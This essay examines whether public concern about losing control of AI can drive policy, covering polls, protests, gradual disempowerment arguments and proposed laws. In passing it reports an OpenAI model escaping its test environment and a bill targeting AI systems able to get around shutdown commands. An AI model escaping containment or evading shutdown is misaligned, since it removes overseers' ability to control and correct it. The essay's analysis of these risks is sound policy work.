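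But an AI-assisted attack is misuse unless the system acted on its own. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment is a better example of lost control, and Engagious was already describing it to focus groups that summer. Gallup's technology category still stood at 1% in early September. The escape didn't close schools or keep anyone home from work, so a more disruptive incident might well have a larger effect. Even then, people might name the damage, such as a power cut, instead of AI.

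A minority can also create demand, since voters committed to one issue can decide a close election even if they are only 3% of the electorate. AI safety seems far from having that many. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, according to the LessWrong essay. A petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, but London has a far larger population than the town.

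A small group can also go directly to politicians. Control AI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, despite very little public demand. In the United States, several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. Such employees are few, but their employers need them and politicians can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. This evidence suggests that a small issue public could influence policy, though more through access and expertise than through votes.

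### Reasons to doubt it

A gradual loss of control might never produce an event that voters could react to. Suppose a bank lets an AI system screen loan applications, then approve them, and then write the rules for approval, until no employee could do the work without it. Each step saves money, and nobody could say when the bank lost control. Climate change shows that a slow danger can worry people for decades without becoming their priority.

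Gradual change can still create public demand when it happens through individual decisions that people can see and oppose. Data centers spread across the country gradually, but each one needed a site and a permit. Loss of control to AI may sometimes offer similar openings, such as when a state proposes letting software decide who gets disability benefits. But campaigners would need many such openings, and most decisions to hand control to AI are made inside companies, which don't have to hold public hearings.

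People's enjoyment of AI seems a weaker obstacle. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation in five countries, in which only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Americans who use chatbots every day also support safety standards. Enjoyment may be a bigger obstacle to a pause or a ban, which could take away something people use or hope for, such as a new medicine. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred safeguards to a ban, which suggests that much of the support would disappear as proposals became stricter.

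Opponents of strict rules also argue that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. The public doesn't find this as compelling as many politicians do. In AP-NORC's September poll, far fewer adults gave high importance to competing with China than to human control. But one survey question doesn't show how people would respond to an advertising campaign, and the LessWrong essay puts the funds of one political group aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz at $125 million. The China argument could also delay rules without persuading voters, by giving politicians a respectable reason to wait.

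Weak early measures might satisfy people too soon if, as in the nudge experiments, people overestimate what such measures will achieve. For example, a law on AI could require a human to approve every important decision, and a worried voter would reasonably think that humans were in control. But the law would change very little if an official approved 300 recommendations a day and had no time to check any of them.

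The lack of a clear event is the most serious of these difficulties, because the climate evidence supports it and better messaging can't easily fix it. China and the benefits of AI are better reasons to expect opposition to a ban than to safeguards.

### When governments and companies need people less

Political demand works only if politicians face consequences for ignoring it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could slowly weaken those consequences. On their account, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever attacked anyone and no single breakthrough occurred.

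They begin with the fact that large institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond voting, since workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. It also gives rulers a reason to keep people educated and healthy. If AI systems do more of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

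For example, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and only 20% of revenue comes from wages and spending, the same strike costs it 10%. The companies have also gained influence over what the government does.

Humans could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't, and a government may likewise fear falling behind another country. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws or the media.

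This creates a timing problem for campaigners. People would probably notice their loss of influence most after they had lost their jobs and bargaining power. They have more leverage now, but less reason to feel alarmed. For example, the influence of the employees who endorsed a ban on superintelligence depends on AI companies still needing human researchers.

Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate elections. Retired people don't work and rarely serve in armies, but politicians compete hard for their votes. The right to vote doesn't depend on being useful to the government. Their argument could still hold, because retirees live under courts, election offices and police forces that working people run. A society where most adults still have jobs offers little evidence about whether those institutions would protect the vote if almost nobody's work were needed.

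*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. Political demand could interrupt that progress. If lost jobs or high electricity bills made voters angry early enough, governments might slow AI while they still depended on those voters. The data center measures are a small example, though few people voted for them out of fear of losing control.

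Slowing down would be only part of a solution. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing disempowerment would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research into how societies can remain guided by human preferences. These measures are much harder to put on a ballot than a yes-or-no question about 546 acres of farmland.

### What politicians have offered

The most ambitious American proposal is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, six weeks before the midterms. It would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would watch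 for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of some, such as the ability to get around a shutdown command. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill addresses human control more directly than any of the data center measures, but it mainly targets powerful systems. The kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe could come from millions of ordinary decisions to hand work to AI systems the agency had approved.

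Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Democrats' victory in November makes the bill more likely to get a hearing, but not necessarily to become law. Many Democrats may not want a ban, and their 54 or more senators may fall short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67.

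The midterms provide almost no evidence on whether voters rewarded politicians for such positions. Sanders wasn't up for reelection. The NBC and AP exit polls asked about data centers, or about AI and data centers together, so a voter who wanted a ban on superintelligence and a voter who wanted a lower electric bill could give the same answer. Governors who promised moratoriums won, but those moratoriums were on data centers.

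British Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He hopes to secure it in 2027 through the G20, a group of major economies. The Straits Times also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

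Britain hasn't held a general election since the announcement, and the next isn't due until 2029. But Burnham's proposal shows that a leader may take up the issue of human control before it tops the public's list of problems. The cyberattack, expert warnings and Britain's coming G20 presidency may all have contributed to the proposal, and their influence is hard to separate from that of public concern.

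Researchers could test voters' reactions without waiting for an election by showing them pairs of invented candidates with party labels and varying each candidate's positions on human control of AI, prices, healthcare and immigration. Half the participants could first read a warning about losing control of AI. If the warning made them more willing to choose a candidate from the other party who promised stricter AI rules, it would have affected their choice of candidate as well as their level of concern.
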